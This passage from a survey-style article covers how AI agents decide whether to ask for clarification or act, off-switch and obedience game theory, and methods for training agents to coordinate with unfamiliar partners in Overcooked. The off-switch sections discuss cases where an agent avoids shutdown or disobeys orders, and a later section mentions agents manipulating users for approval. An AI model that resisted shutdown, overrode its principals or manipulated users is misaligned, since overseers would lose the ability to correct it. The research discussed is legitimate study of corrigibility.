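where 0.56 is the chance that the developer means closed accounts and says so, and 0.06 is the chance that they say so by mistake. Asking still beats acting. But an agent that trusted every answer completely would expect 9 from its question and get only 3.

### How REVOIR estimates the two values

A real assistant doesn't start with a list of readings, probabilities and payoffs. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses a language model to estimate them. At each turn it goes through these steps:

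1. It proposes several guesses about the user's intent (five in the question-answering tests) and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. It rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as its belief.
2. It drafts an answer or plan and scores the draft against each guess. The average of these scores, weighted by the belief, is the immediate value of acting.
3. If the user can correct the result, it simulates the correction that a user with each intent would write, updates its belief and scores a second attempt. It adds the value of that attempt, less the cost of the correction, multiplied by the chance that the user will need to correct it. In the question-answering tests, it took this chance to be one minus the probability of its best guess, so 30% for a 70/30 belief.
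4. It drafts several questions, simulates how a user with each intent would answer, and estimates how well it could act after each answer. It then subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.

REVOIR asks its best question if asking is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts. In the question-answering tests, messages up to a word limit carried no penalty, and the penalty for longer messages rose to 1 at twice the limit. An impatient user could set a low limit.

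Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR needed no training, but it did use other users' preferences as examples. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

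Language models played all the users, so the results depend on how closely these simulations match real people. The researchers tested one mismatch, in which the user answered 20% of questions with replies that REVOIR's internal user model didn't include, such as "Just go with your best guess". When its first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the agent needs to know both which accounts to delete and which of two databases to delete them from. If neither answer alone would make the deletion safe enough, REVOIR could give each question a value of zero, even though asking both would be well worth it.

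### Asking until the uncertainty is low

A simpler method is to keep asking until the belief is concentrated enough. Designers usually measure this by entropy:

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two readings are equally likely. The 70/30 belief about the accounts has an entropy of 0.88 bits, whether or not there is a backup. A fixed entropy threshold therefore gives the same decision in both cases, although the agent should ask when there is no backup and act when there is one. With these payoffs and reliable answers, if a mistake would be permanent, the agent should act without asking only if it is at least 97% sure. With a backup and a developer who notices mistakes, it can act on the more likely reading.

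Another method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, the largest expected drop in entropy. This can favour questions whose answers don't affect what the agent does. If an agent has ten equally likely readings of a request and nine lead to the same patch, a question that separates those nine greatly reduces entropy without changing the patch.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared these methods on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. The table gives average results per conversation for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. REVOIR and the information-gain method, which also subtracts a penalty for messages, were run at their highest word limits. In ReAct, the ordinary approach, a model reasons in words and then decides for itself whether to ask.

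| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Correctness | Questions + corrections when the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |

The differences in correctness are small, but the useful range is also narrow. The same model scored 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.62 when it already had the right answer and only had to reword it. REVOIR's clearer advantage is that it asked less than half as many questions once users could correct it. ReAct was about as accurate as REVOIR with this model, but with GPT-5.4-mini it rarely asked questions and its answers were clearly worse.

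Giving the model more time to reason didn't fix this. GPT-5.4-mini was run with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions and its answers didn't steadily improve. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The extra reasoning seems to have gone mostly into writing a better answer rather than considering whether the user had meant something else.

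Sometimes an assistant can avoid the choice by covering several readings of a request. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with some reasoning, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Its direct answers scored higher than those of every method that could ask questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. This works well for a question about a film, but an agent that is unsure which of two groups of accounts to delete can't safely delete both.

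Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used information gain to train a small model to ask better questions. Its reward for a question Q and answer A was

R = log P(goal | conversation, Q, A) − log P(goal | conversation)

averaged over the words of the user's true goal. In other words, a question earned more if the answer made the true goal easier to predict. The simulated user had to be strict and reveal details only in reply to a specific question. With a more forthcoming user, the model could have earned the reward by asking something generic.

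Researchers tested the model on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from customers of an online shop and an airline. A small agent's success rate was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% when the model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that a language-model judge rated highly, the model asked 2.9 questions per task and the success rate fell to 13.2%, which suggests that a highly rated question can still give the agent little of the information it needs.

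### Asking the user or checking the facts

An agent can also be unsure about things it shouldn't need to ask the user about. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 cases of missing information in τ-bench. They found that 89.1% concerned the world, such as whether the airline's rules allowed a change, and 10.9% concerned what the customer wanted. The agent could look for the answers to questions about the world itself.

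Their method, PROUR, separates these two kinds of doubt. It makes five guesses about the user's goal and, for each guess k, estimates a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next action. If p̄ is the average of these distributions, then

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

The part in square brackets measures how much the guesses disagree about what to do next. The last part measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew the goal.

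Suppose a customer asks for "a later flight". They might mean later that day or later that week, and each calls for a different search. The agent's uncertainty about the request is high, so it should ask. If the agent is unsure whether the ticket can be changed, whichever the customer meant, its uncertainty about the facts is high, and it should check the fare rules. When both uncertainties are high, PROUR asks the user first, because the facts it needs to check may depend on the answer.

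On τ-bench, PROUR raised the agent's average success rate from 17.40% to 28.17%. The best earlier method reached 23.60%. A version of PROUR that could only ask the user reached 25.15%, and one that could only check facts reached 22.85%. These low scores come from a small agent model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised success from 37.12% to 48.20%. The tests used only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

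PROUR avoids one problem with measuring doubt about intent, because it doesn't count interpretations that lead to the same action as disagreement. But it still ignores the stakes. Li and colleagues used the same two thresholds throughout, so the agent didn't have to be any surer to cancel a flight than to search for one.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, draws a similar distinction using only a prompt. The agent reports separately how confident it is in its next action and how incomplete the request seems, and it asks for clarification when the incompleteness rating passes a threshold. Half the test tasks were deliberately incomplete. The measure was F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that it had reason to ask. On household tasks, across five models including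 GPT-5.1, F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. F1 here measures how well agents spot missing information, some of which may not have been worth asking about.

### How rarely models ask

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person tells an AI system which pieces to place. The person sees the target pattern and the system sees 24 similar-looking pieces, so "the pink spiral piece" may describe two of them. In the recorded games, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece only 53% of the time.

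When the researchers replayed the instructions with images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. With written descriptions of the board, the figures were 1.6%, 8.8% and 23.8%. With images, GPT-5's questions were fairly well targeted. It asked on 22.3% of the turns where the original player had chosen the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of those where the player had chosen correctly.

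The models may have asked so little partly because their stated uncertainty often didn't reflect how likely they were to be wrong. It rose when the instructions became vaguer, but it barely changed when the researchers added look-alike pieces to the board, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often switched to one of the look-alikes and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right piece. A method such as REVOIR would have trouble here too, because it assigns no value to a question when its belief contains only one serious candidate.

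Poelitz and colleagues also asked 210 people to judge recorded moves as if they were giving the instructions. When they saw only the system's usual message and not the board, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. If the developer in the accounts example likewise caught only 22% of wrong deletions, the value of acting with a backup would fall from 9.4 to about 2.8, far below the value of asking.

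Better messages helped. When the system described which piece it had placed, people accepted 57% of wrong moves. When it also expressed doubt on about half of the moves that the researchers knew to be wrong, this fell to 36%, and people still accepted 74% of right moves. But a deployed system doesn't know which of its moves are wrong, and when the researchers used GPT-4.1's own uncertainty to decide where to place the same expressions of doubt, people accepted 50% of wrong moves and only 60% of right ones. A coding agent is therefore probably safer stating exactly what it did ("I deleted the 212 accounts unused since last December") than adding "I may be wrong" whenever its confidence is low.

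### The off-switch game

An agent can also defer by proposing a particular action and letting the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent whose goal is to help someone has a reason to defer. The robot in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

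Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the action's value and never errs would allow it only when it is good, so deferring to them is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate of ε, deferring is worth

0.6 · (1 − ε) · 10 − 0.4 · ε · 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4.

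The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the stakes are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should defer only if the person's error rate is below 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

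With a person who never errs, the robot always does at least as well by deferring, for the same reason that a free answer never hurts. It can lose by deferring when the person makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and the person is much more likely to allow better actions. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and deferring could only lose value.

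Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot less sure of itself, so that it keeps deferring, makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

Some errors in the robot's model of the person's values also remove its reason to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function leaves the robot with no reason to follow a shutdown command. A robot that wrongly rules out the person's real objection will treat the command as a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, checked piece of code works correctly.

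*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should under several conditions, including that the person never asks for a shutdown they don't need and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. Both are hard to guarantee with real people. For example, someone may well press a shutdown button because a harmless noise startled them, and the agent may not have heard it.

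### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the basic off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth to them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown, because it knows things the person doesn't. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected reward, but it can make the agent defer less often.

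Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through a case in which asking fails for a related reason. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see this. From experience, she gives a 30% chance that such a retrieval is dangerous. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a dangerous one −840, so she expects

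0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49

and would let it go ahead. If the robot asks and she treats the question as routine, she will approve. The robot can predict this, and a question costs 100, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls.

If the robot and the operator both understood a question to mean "I have found a problem", the operator would stop the robot. Tong calculates that this convention would be worth 96 per retrieval on average, even though the robot starts out unsure whether the operator has these values.

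Tong describes the same problem with a coding agent that finds a hidden bug while working for a chief executive who can't read code. If the agent asks, "May I go ahead with the login changes?", the executive has no reason to say no. The executive would have a reason if the agent said, "These changes will cause some logins to fail at busy times. Should I go ahead?"

### Whether to obey fallible people

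In the off-switch game, the person can only allow or stop an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives orders and a robot that can disobey them. It compares the robot's reward with what the robot would have earned by following every order.

Milli and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes disobey orders. Their robot learns the person's values from all the orders so far, including the latest one, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Following the order is always one of its options, so if its model is right, it can't expect to do worse than an obedient robot. They prove that it does better unless the person always gives the best order.

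Someone with a β of 1 who prefers tea to coffee by one unit will order tea 73% of the time. An obedient robot will bring them the worse drink the other 27% of the time. A robot that has seen enough of their orders will bring tea every time, and so gain an average of 0.27 units per order over the obedient one.

But this helps only if every coffee order is a slip. If the person likes coffee on cold mornings and the robot's model doesn't include the weather, the robot will bring tea on the days they want coffee. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many possible reasons for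 an order in the robot's model rather than too few.

A robot's model of a person can be accurate overall and still be a poor basis for disobeying them. Suppose that out of 100 orders, 90 make sense under the model, 5 are slips and 5 reflect wishes the model can't represent. The model interprets 95 of the orders correctly, but the robot overrides the 10 that don't make sense under the model, and half of those overrides are wrong. To judge whether disobedience is safe, a designer should check the cases where the robot would override someone rather than rely on the model's overall accuracy.

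How the robot learns also affects how obedient it is. It can act on the single set of values that best fits the person's orders, ignoring any earlier belief. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot will follow a first order whenever some set of values would make that order the best choice. It also acts the same way whatever value of β it assumes. A robot that instead averages over its whole belief is optimal if its model is right, but a wrong β can change its actions.

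Milli and colleagues have the robot check its model of the person by obeying every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulations). For each order, the robot calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations this improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete. The test assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which they acknowledge real people don't follow exactly.

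"Should Robots be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The strongest objection is that obedience can also do serious harm. The paper notes that a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. A robot that obeyed all of its first ten orders would allow this if the child's order were the third.

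The robot in their model also has no way to ask. If it could ask, a robot that suspected a slip could tell the person what it had noticed and let them decide, which respects their intent better than quietly doing something else. If someone orders coffee and the robot expects tea, asking "Coffee today?" takes almost no time. Disobedience is easier to defend when nobody can answer in time, or when the person's answer would be no more reliable than their order, as with the toddler in the car.

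## Training a system for partners it has never met

A coding assistant has not worked with most of its users before, so it has to start work before it knows how they behave. Researchers use the term *zero-shot coordination* for working well with a new partner without practising together first. They often study it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Both then receive 20 points.

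Carroll and colleagues gave this version five kitchens, which cause different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they share a narrow loop and have to settle on a direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer than the other to some of the jobs. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

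### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone was available as a training partner, and the other simulated the person in tests.

Some agents learned by self-play, in which an agent's partners are copies of itself. Others learned in a population of agents that all played one another, with altered copies of the best replacing the worst. A third group learned to cook alongside the training clone. The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like those they had trained with, but with the test clone they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The agents trained with a clone did much better.

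Part of the drop came from having a weaker partner. But a benchmark agent trained with the test clone scored far more with it than the self-play agents did, so they could have earned most of the missing points even with that partner.

The researchers also tried a planning algorithm. It did well when they gave it an exact copy of the test clone, but got stuck in loops when they gave it the clone from the other half of the same recordings. A planner that relies on every detail of its human model can fail even when the model is roughly right.

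Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a clone scored significantly higher overall. They led in three kitchens and were about level with the best alternative in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same route, even when someone stood in the way, so people learned to keep clear.

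### How self-play produces private conventions

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to show why self-play agents become rigid. Two players, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid, with one goal square above them and one below. They score only when they stand on different goal squares.

Suppose red goes up with probability p and blue goes down with probability q. They end up on different squares with probability

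p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

Suppose red and blue succeed only if one goes up and the other goes down. If red goes up with probability p and blue goes down with probability q, their chance of success changes at a rate of 2q − 1 as p increases. So if blue happens to start out going down 51% of the time, red does better by going up more often. That makes going down better for blue, and soon red always goes up and blue always goes down. A training run in which blue starts at 49% ends with red always going down and blue always going up. Both pairs play perfectly, but if red from one run meets blue from the other, they head for the same square.

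Self-play avoids this problem in a game like Go because the opponent learns to exploit a fixed habit, so the agent has to keep changing. But in a cooperative game, once a pair has a rule that works, neither player gains by changing alone.

Carroll and colleagues saw the same rigidity in their kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. If the person filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from the top.

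### Partners who vary in skill and style

One remedy is to train the agent with many partners who have settled on different rules. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and save each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from novices to experts. They then train a new agent to play well with all of these partners, which are frozen so that the new agent has to adapt to them.

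The agent did much better when it had trained with less skilled partners as well as finished experts. Paired with a clone of human players, it helped deliver 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it had trained with the experts alone. Paired with an untrained partner, it helped deliver 8.6, compared with 1.0. Adding training partners with different kinds of neural network brought no further gain. In a study with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agent scored significantly higher than agents trained with a clone, and people preferred it.

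Designers can also reward partners for playing in unusual ways. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2022 with maximum-entropy populations. In the version that Sheng and Paleja (2026) use in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, an agent that takes action a in situation s earns a bonus of

−log π̄(a | s)

where π̄ is the average probability that the population gives to that action. An action with an average probability of 50% earns 0.7, and one with 5% earns 3.0. But different movements aren't always different strategies. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may need exactly the same help.

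A population also contains a limited number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which avoids this limit by using a generative model to create partners. The model learns to compress a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that describes how someone plays, and to turn any such list back into actions. Drawing a new z for every training game gives the agent a new partner, often a blend of those in the recordings. If the designer has some human games, GAMMA can find their average z and draw partners from near it.

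Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen where the cooks chose between onion and tomato soup. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population scored 64, while an agent trained with partners that GAMMA generated after learning from the same population scored 88. But GAMMA can't generate behaviour that is missing from its data. When the researchers trained it on a population that never used tomatoes, it never produced a partner who did, and the resulting agent played badly with people.

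An agent also needs to be able to respond differently to different partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an agent to switch among five or six "skills", each a way of acting for several steps, and rewarded it for keeping them distinct. For comparison, they trained another agent by fictitious co-play with the same 16 partners. With partners that neither had met, the skill-based agent scored higher in all five kitchens, for example 173 to 138 in Cramped Room. It also did better than an earlier skill-based agent in every kitchen when 24 people played with both.

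### Varying the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues tested this with cross-environment cooperation, which is ordinary self-play with a different setting in every game. In the game with two goal squares, a rule like "red goes up" stops working when the squares move, so the agent has to notice where they are and which one its partner is heading for.

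The agent scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout it had never seen, where a player who adapts perfectly would score 0.955. A fictitious co-play agent coped with new partners in its training layout better than a self-play agent did, but it failed when the squares moved. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens for Overcooked. People scored higher with agents trained in these kitchens than with population-trained agents, and they rated the cooperation better than with any other method tested.

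Moving things around doesn't remove every private rule, though. Suppose two agents have to meet at either of two goals. The rule "go to the one further left" works wherever the goals are, so agents trained through self-play can still learn it, and they will then fail to meet a partner who prefers the right-hand goal.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a meeting game of this kind. Agents trained with cross-environment cooperation handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. Jha and colleagues had already tried varying partners and settings together, without much success. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play.

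The researchers first train several partners separately by self-play, each across many generated kitchens. They keep early, middle and late versions of six partners, making 18 in total, and hold back two more for testing. They then freeze the partners and train the main agent, pairing it with a random partner in a random kitchen each time.

In the second stage, the agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. It maximises

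E[S(π_c, π_p; m)] − λ · E[−log p(s_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)]

Here S is the score that the agent π_c gets with partner π_p in kitchen m, z_t is the agent's internal summary of the game so far, and a_t is its own next action. The second term is the prediction error, weighted by λ. To predict whether a pot is about to gain an onion, the agent must be able to tell whether its partner is about to add one, so the prediction task pushes it to learn about partners as well as kitchens. Agents trained without this task did clearly worse with partners from other training runs.

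In the meeting game with both new partners and new goal positions, cross-environment cooperation scored about half as much as the new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. The researchers then tested the five standard Overcooked kitchens. The methods designed for a single kitchen had trained in each one separately, while Cross-Environment Co-Play had trained in none of them but still had the highest average score with partners from other training runs. In a further 100 generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and Cross-Environment Co-Play again beat cross-environment cooperation.

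These new kitchens resembled the five standard ones, because Jha and colleagues' program, which Zhang and colleagues reused, keeps the standard walls and moves the pots, onions, dishes and hatches. The results show that an agent can cope with rearranged kitchens, but not that it could learn a different task, such as cleaning.

Seventy-three people also played with six agents in random order, each person in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than every other method in both kitchens. Participants found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

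The agent seems to have learned to judge its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal summary to identify whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. With people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also used this information. In one situation, a nearby pot held one onion and a pot further away held two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually dropped its onion in the nearby pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a weaker partner, it tended to go to the further pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

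Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each population acted in the same situations, with zero meaning that they all acted alike. Their own partners averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.34 for maximum-entropy populations, so more varied partners probably don't explain the method's success. The varied kitchens and the prediction task seem more important, though the researchers say they don't fully understand how the prediction task helps.

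### Partners who have to take detours

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without changing the kitchen. They pick a situation, such as a cook standing on a particular square, and penalise partners for getting close to it. The partners still have to deliver soup, so they learn another way to do it, which depends on the situation blocked.

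Blocking something essential, such as picking up a dish, would make a partner useless, so the method estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually stops using the most damaging ones. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with partners that have blocks, and it is never told what is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tested this in Overcooked and in a game where four agents have to reach four different squares. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the squares, so agents from different training runs rarely settle on the same one. The table shows average scores when agents play with copies of themselves and with agents trained by the same method in a different run.

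| Training method | Four squares: copies | Four squares: other runs | Counter Circuit: copies | Counter Circuit: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 | 158 | 32 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 103 | 107 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 | 87 | 83 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 | 66 | 74 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | – | – | 82 | 52 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 246 | 168 |

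Both kinds of training partner mattered. In Counter Circuit, the score with agents from other runs fell from 168 to 38 when the blocked partners were left out of training, and to 69 when the copies were left out. When 40 people played with the agents, those trained with state blocking had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

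The comparison gives state blocking some advantage, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but followed the published versions of the other methods. Rankings also change from study to study. GAMMA clearly improved on maximum-entropy populations when Liang and colleagues tested both with people, but it scored slightly lower than them in Counter Circuit in Kang and colleagues' comparison. Each group found its own method best, so a designer should be cautious about the size of any one lead.

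### Steering the team

The methods so far train an agent to fit in with whatever its partner does. Sheng and Paleja argue that this can produce an agent that gets along with everyone but never helps the team find a better way to work. Their agent also tries to influence its partners.

They first train a pool of varied teams. An agent in the pool earns a bonus if its action makes a teammate more likely to do something useful in the next few steps, as when it leaves an onion within the teammate's reach. A separate network then learns to recognise which team in the pool a game most resembles. If p(m) is the probability it gives to team m, and S(m) is that team's normal score on a scale from 0 to 1, the current quality of the teamwork is

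Q = Σ_m p(m) · S(m)

The main agent earns an extra reward whenever Q rises. Suppose a game looks 70% like a team that scores 0.4 and 30% like one that scores 0.9, so Q is 0.55. If the agent's actions change those percentages to 40% and 60%, Q rises to 0.70 and the agent earns an extra 0.15.

Thirty people tested the steering agent, ten one-on-one and twenty in pairs that formed teams of three with it. In a kitchen that needed a long chain of handovers, people playing one-on-one scored 251 with the steering agent, 217 with an agent from a maximum-entropy population and 174 with GAMMA. Teams of three did significantly better with the steering agent in Forced Coordination. But only four of the twelve comparisons reached statistical significance, and people trusted the agent less than their human teammates.

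Steering a partner is fairly safe in Overcooked because the players share a score. But a coding agent rewarded for accepted patches could learn to make developers less critical, much as the models in the second section learned to manipulate users for approval.

### Behaviour that no simulated partner shows

All these methods train an agent to maximise its average score across its training partners. If none of those partners behaves in a certain way, the agent gets no direct training in how to respond to that behaviour. Designers who look only at the average may also miss the problem, because an agent that scores 100 with nine people in ten and 0 with the tenth still averages 90.

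*PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners who do only part of the job. Some partners plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. With a partner like this, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot and waited. An agent trained with the paper's own population, which was semantically more varied, put in about five per game. Another partner filled the pots but never started them cooking. With that partner, the self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per game and served nothing. The fictitious co-play agent also served nothing, and the paper's own agent served less than one soup per game.

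Simulated novices can also play badly for different reasons than human ones. An untrained network knows nothing about the task, while a human beginner usually understands that soup needs a dish but struggles with the controls. People may also stop to read a message, try to teach the agent, or block its way to see what it does. Simulated partners usually keep the same policy throughout a game, but people learn and change their minds, so the agent needs a way to detect such changes during the task.

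Human recordings can fill some of these gaps, but the evidence on how much they help is mixed. Strouse and colleagues trained agents without any, and these did better with people than agents trained with a clone. But in Liang and colleagues' kitchen with two kinds of soup, training with a clone beat all the older methods that used only simulated partners. One explanation is that simulated partners cover most of what people do in a simple kitchen, but miss more as the number of possible strategies grows. Liang and colleagues got their best results by training GAMMA on simulated partners and then adjusting it with a few dozen human games. This version beat the best older method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen.

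### What learned social norms add

People who have never met can often coordinate because they share unwritten rules, such as letting someone with a heavy load go first. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such rules from 3,456 short games among 96 people. In each game, one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing. Players gained points for crossing first, lost points for changing speed, and lost many more if they collided.

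The researchers found three differences between smooth crossings and bad ones. In smooth crossings, it soon became clear who would go first, and it was usually the player with the better starting position or speed. One player also claimed priority while the other gave way, whereas in bad crossings both tended to push ahead or both hesitated.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into prompts for language models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When playing with people, the network based on the principles reached a combined score nearly four times that of a network based on a prompt that only described the task. It also beat the average for pairs of people by 43%. It beat a network based on a prompt to put avoiding collisions first by only 12%, but that is probably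 the fairer comparison, because both prompts gave the model some advice on how to behave.

In games between programs, none of the agents trained to imitate the human recordings did as well as the one that followed the norms. An agent trained only on the smoothest human games did worse than one trained on all of them, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

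An explicit norm can therefore help in situations the recordings don't cover. Human data is still necessary, since the researchers needed thousands of games to find these three norms. The norms also come from one kind of encounter in which each player had their own score, so a designer would have to check whether they hold when people share a task.

Language models may already know some human conventions from their training text. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), models including GPT-6 Astra write programs that play a newer version of Overcooked and the cooperative card games Hanabi and Yokai. Some of the Hanabi programs use conventions from the H-group, a community of human players, while others must interpret hints without being given any conventions.

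### Choosing a training method

The choice depends mainly on how many recordings of people the designer has and how much the partners and settings will vary.

| Human recordings | Similar partners in a familiar setting | Varied partners or new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fictitious co-play or state blocking | Cross-Environment Co-Play |
| A few dozen games | Training with a clone | GAMMA, with partners drawn from around the human games |
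| Thousands of games | A clone or generative model trained on people | The same, with explicit norms for situations the recordings miss |

Cross-Environment Co-Play needs a program that generates realistic settings, and such a program is easier to write for kitchens than for hospitals. GAMMA was tested in kitchens that the agents had trained in, so a designer who expects new settings should also vary the settings during training. Steering is worth adding when good teamwork takes a long chain of steps that agents rarely discover by chance and the score can be trusted.

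For a coding assistant, new settings are unfamiliar code bases, and varied partners include the vague requesters and expert nitpickers from the first section. The designer should train the assistant on many combinations of the two. An assistant trained with nitpickers only on small projects may learn to be careful only when a project is small, and then make careless changes for a nitpicker with a large one.

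## Testing with simulated and real people

An assistant's training score only shows how well it works with its training partners. To find out how it will do with anyone else, a designer can test it in four stages, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Test partner | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human models held back from training | The assistant hasn't just memorised its training partners' habits. | Whether any of these models resemble people |
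| Partners built to break each stated assumption | The fallback works in the situations tested. | How often people break the assumption, and which assumptions nobody wrote down |
| User simulators | The assistant can get through long, varied conversations. | Whether real users would behave this way |
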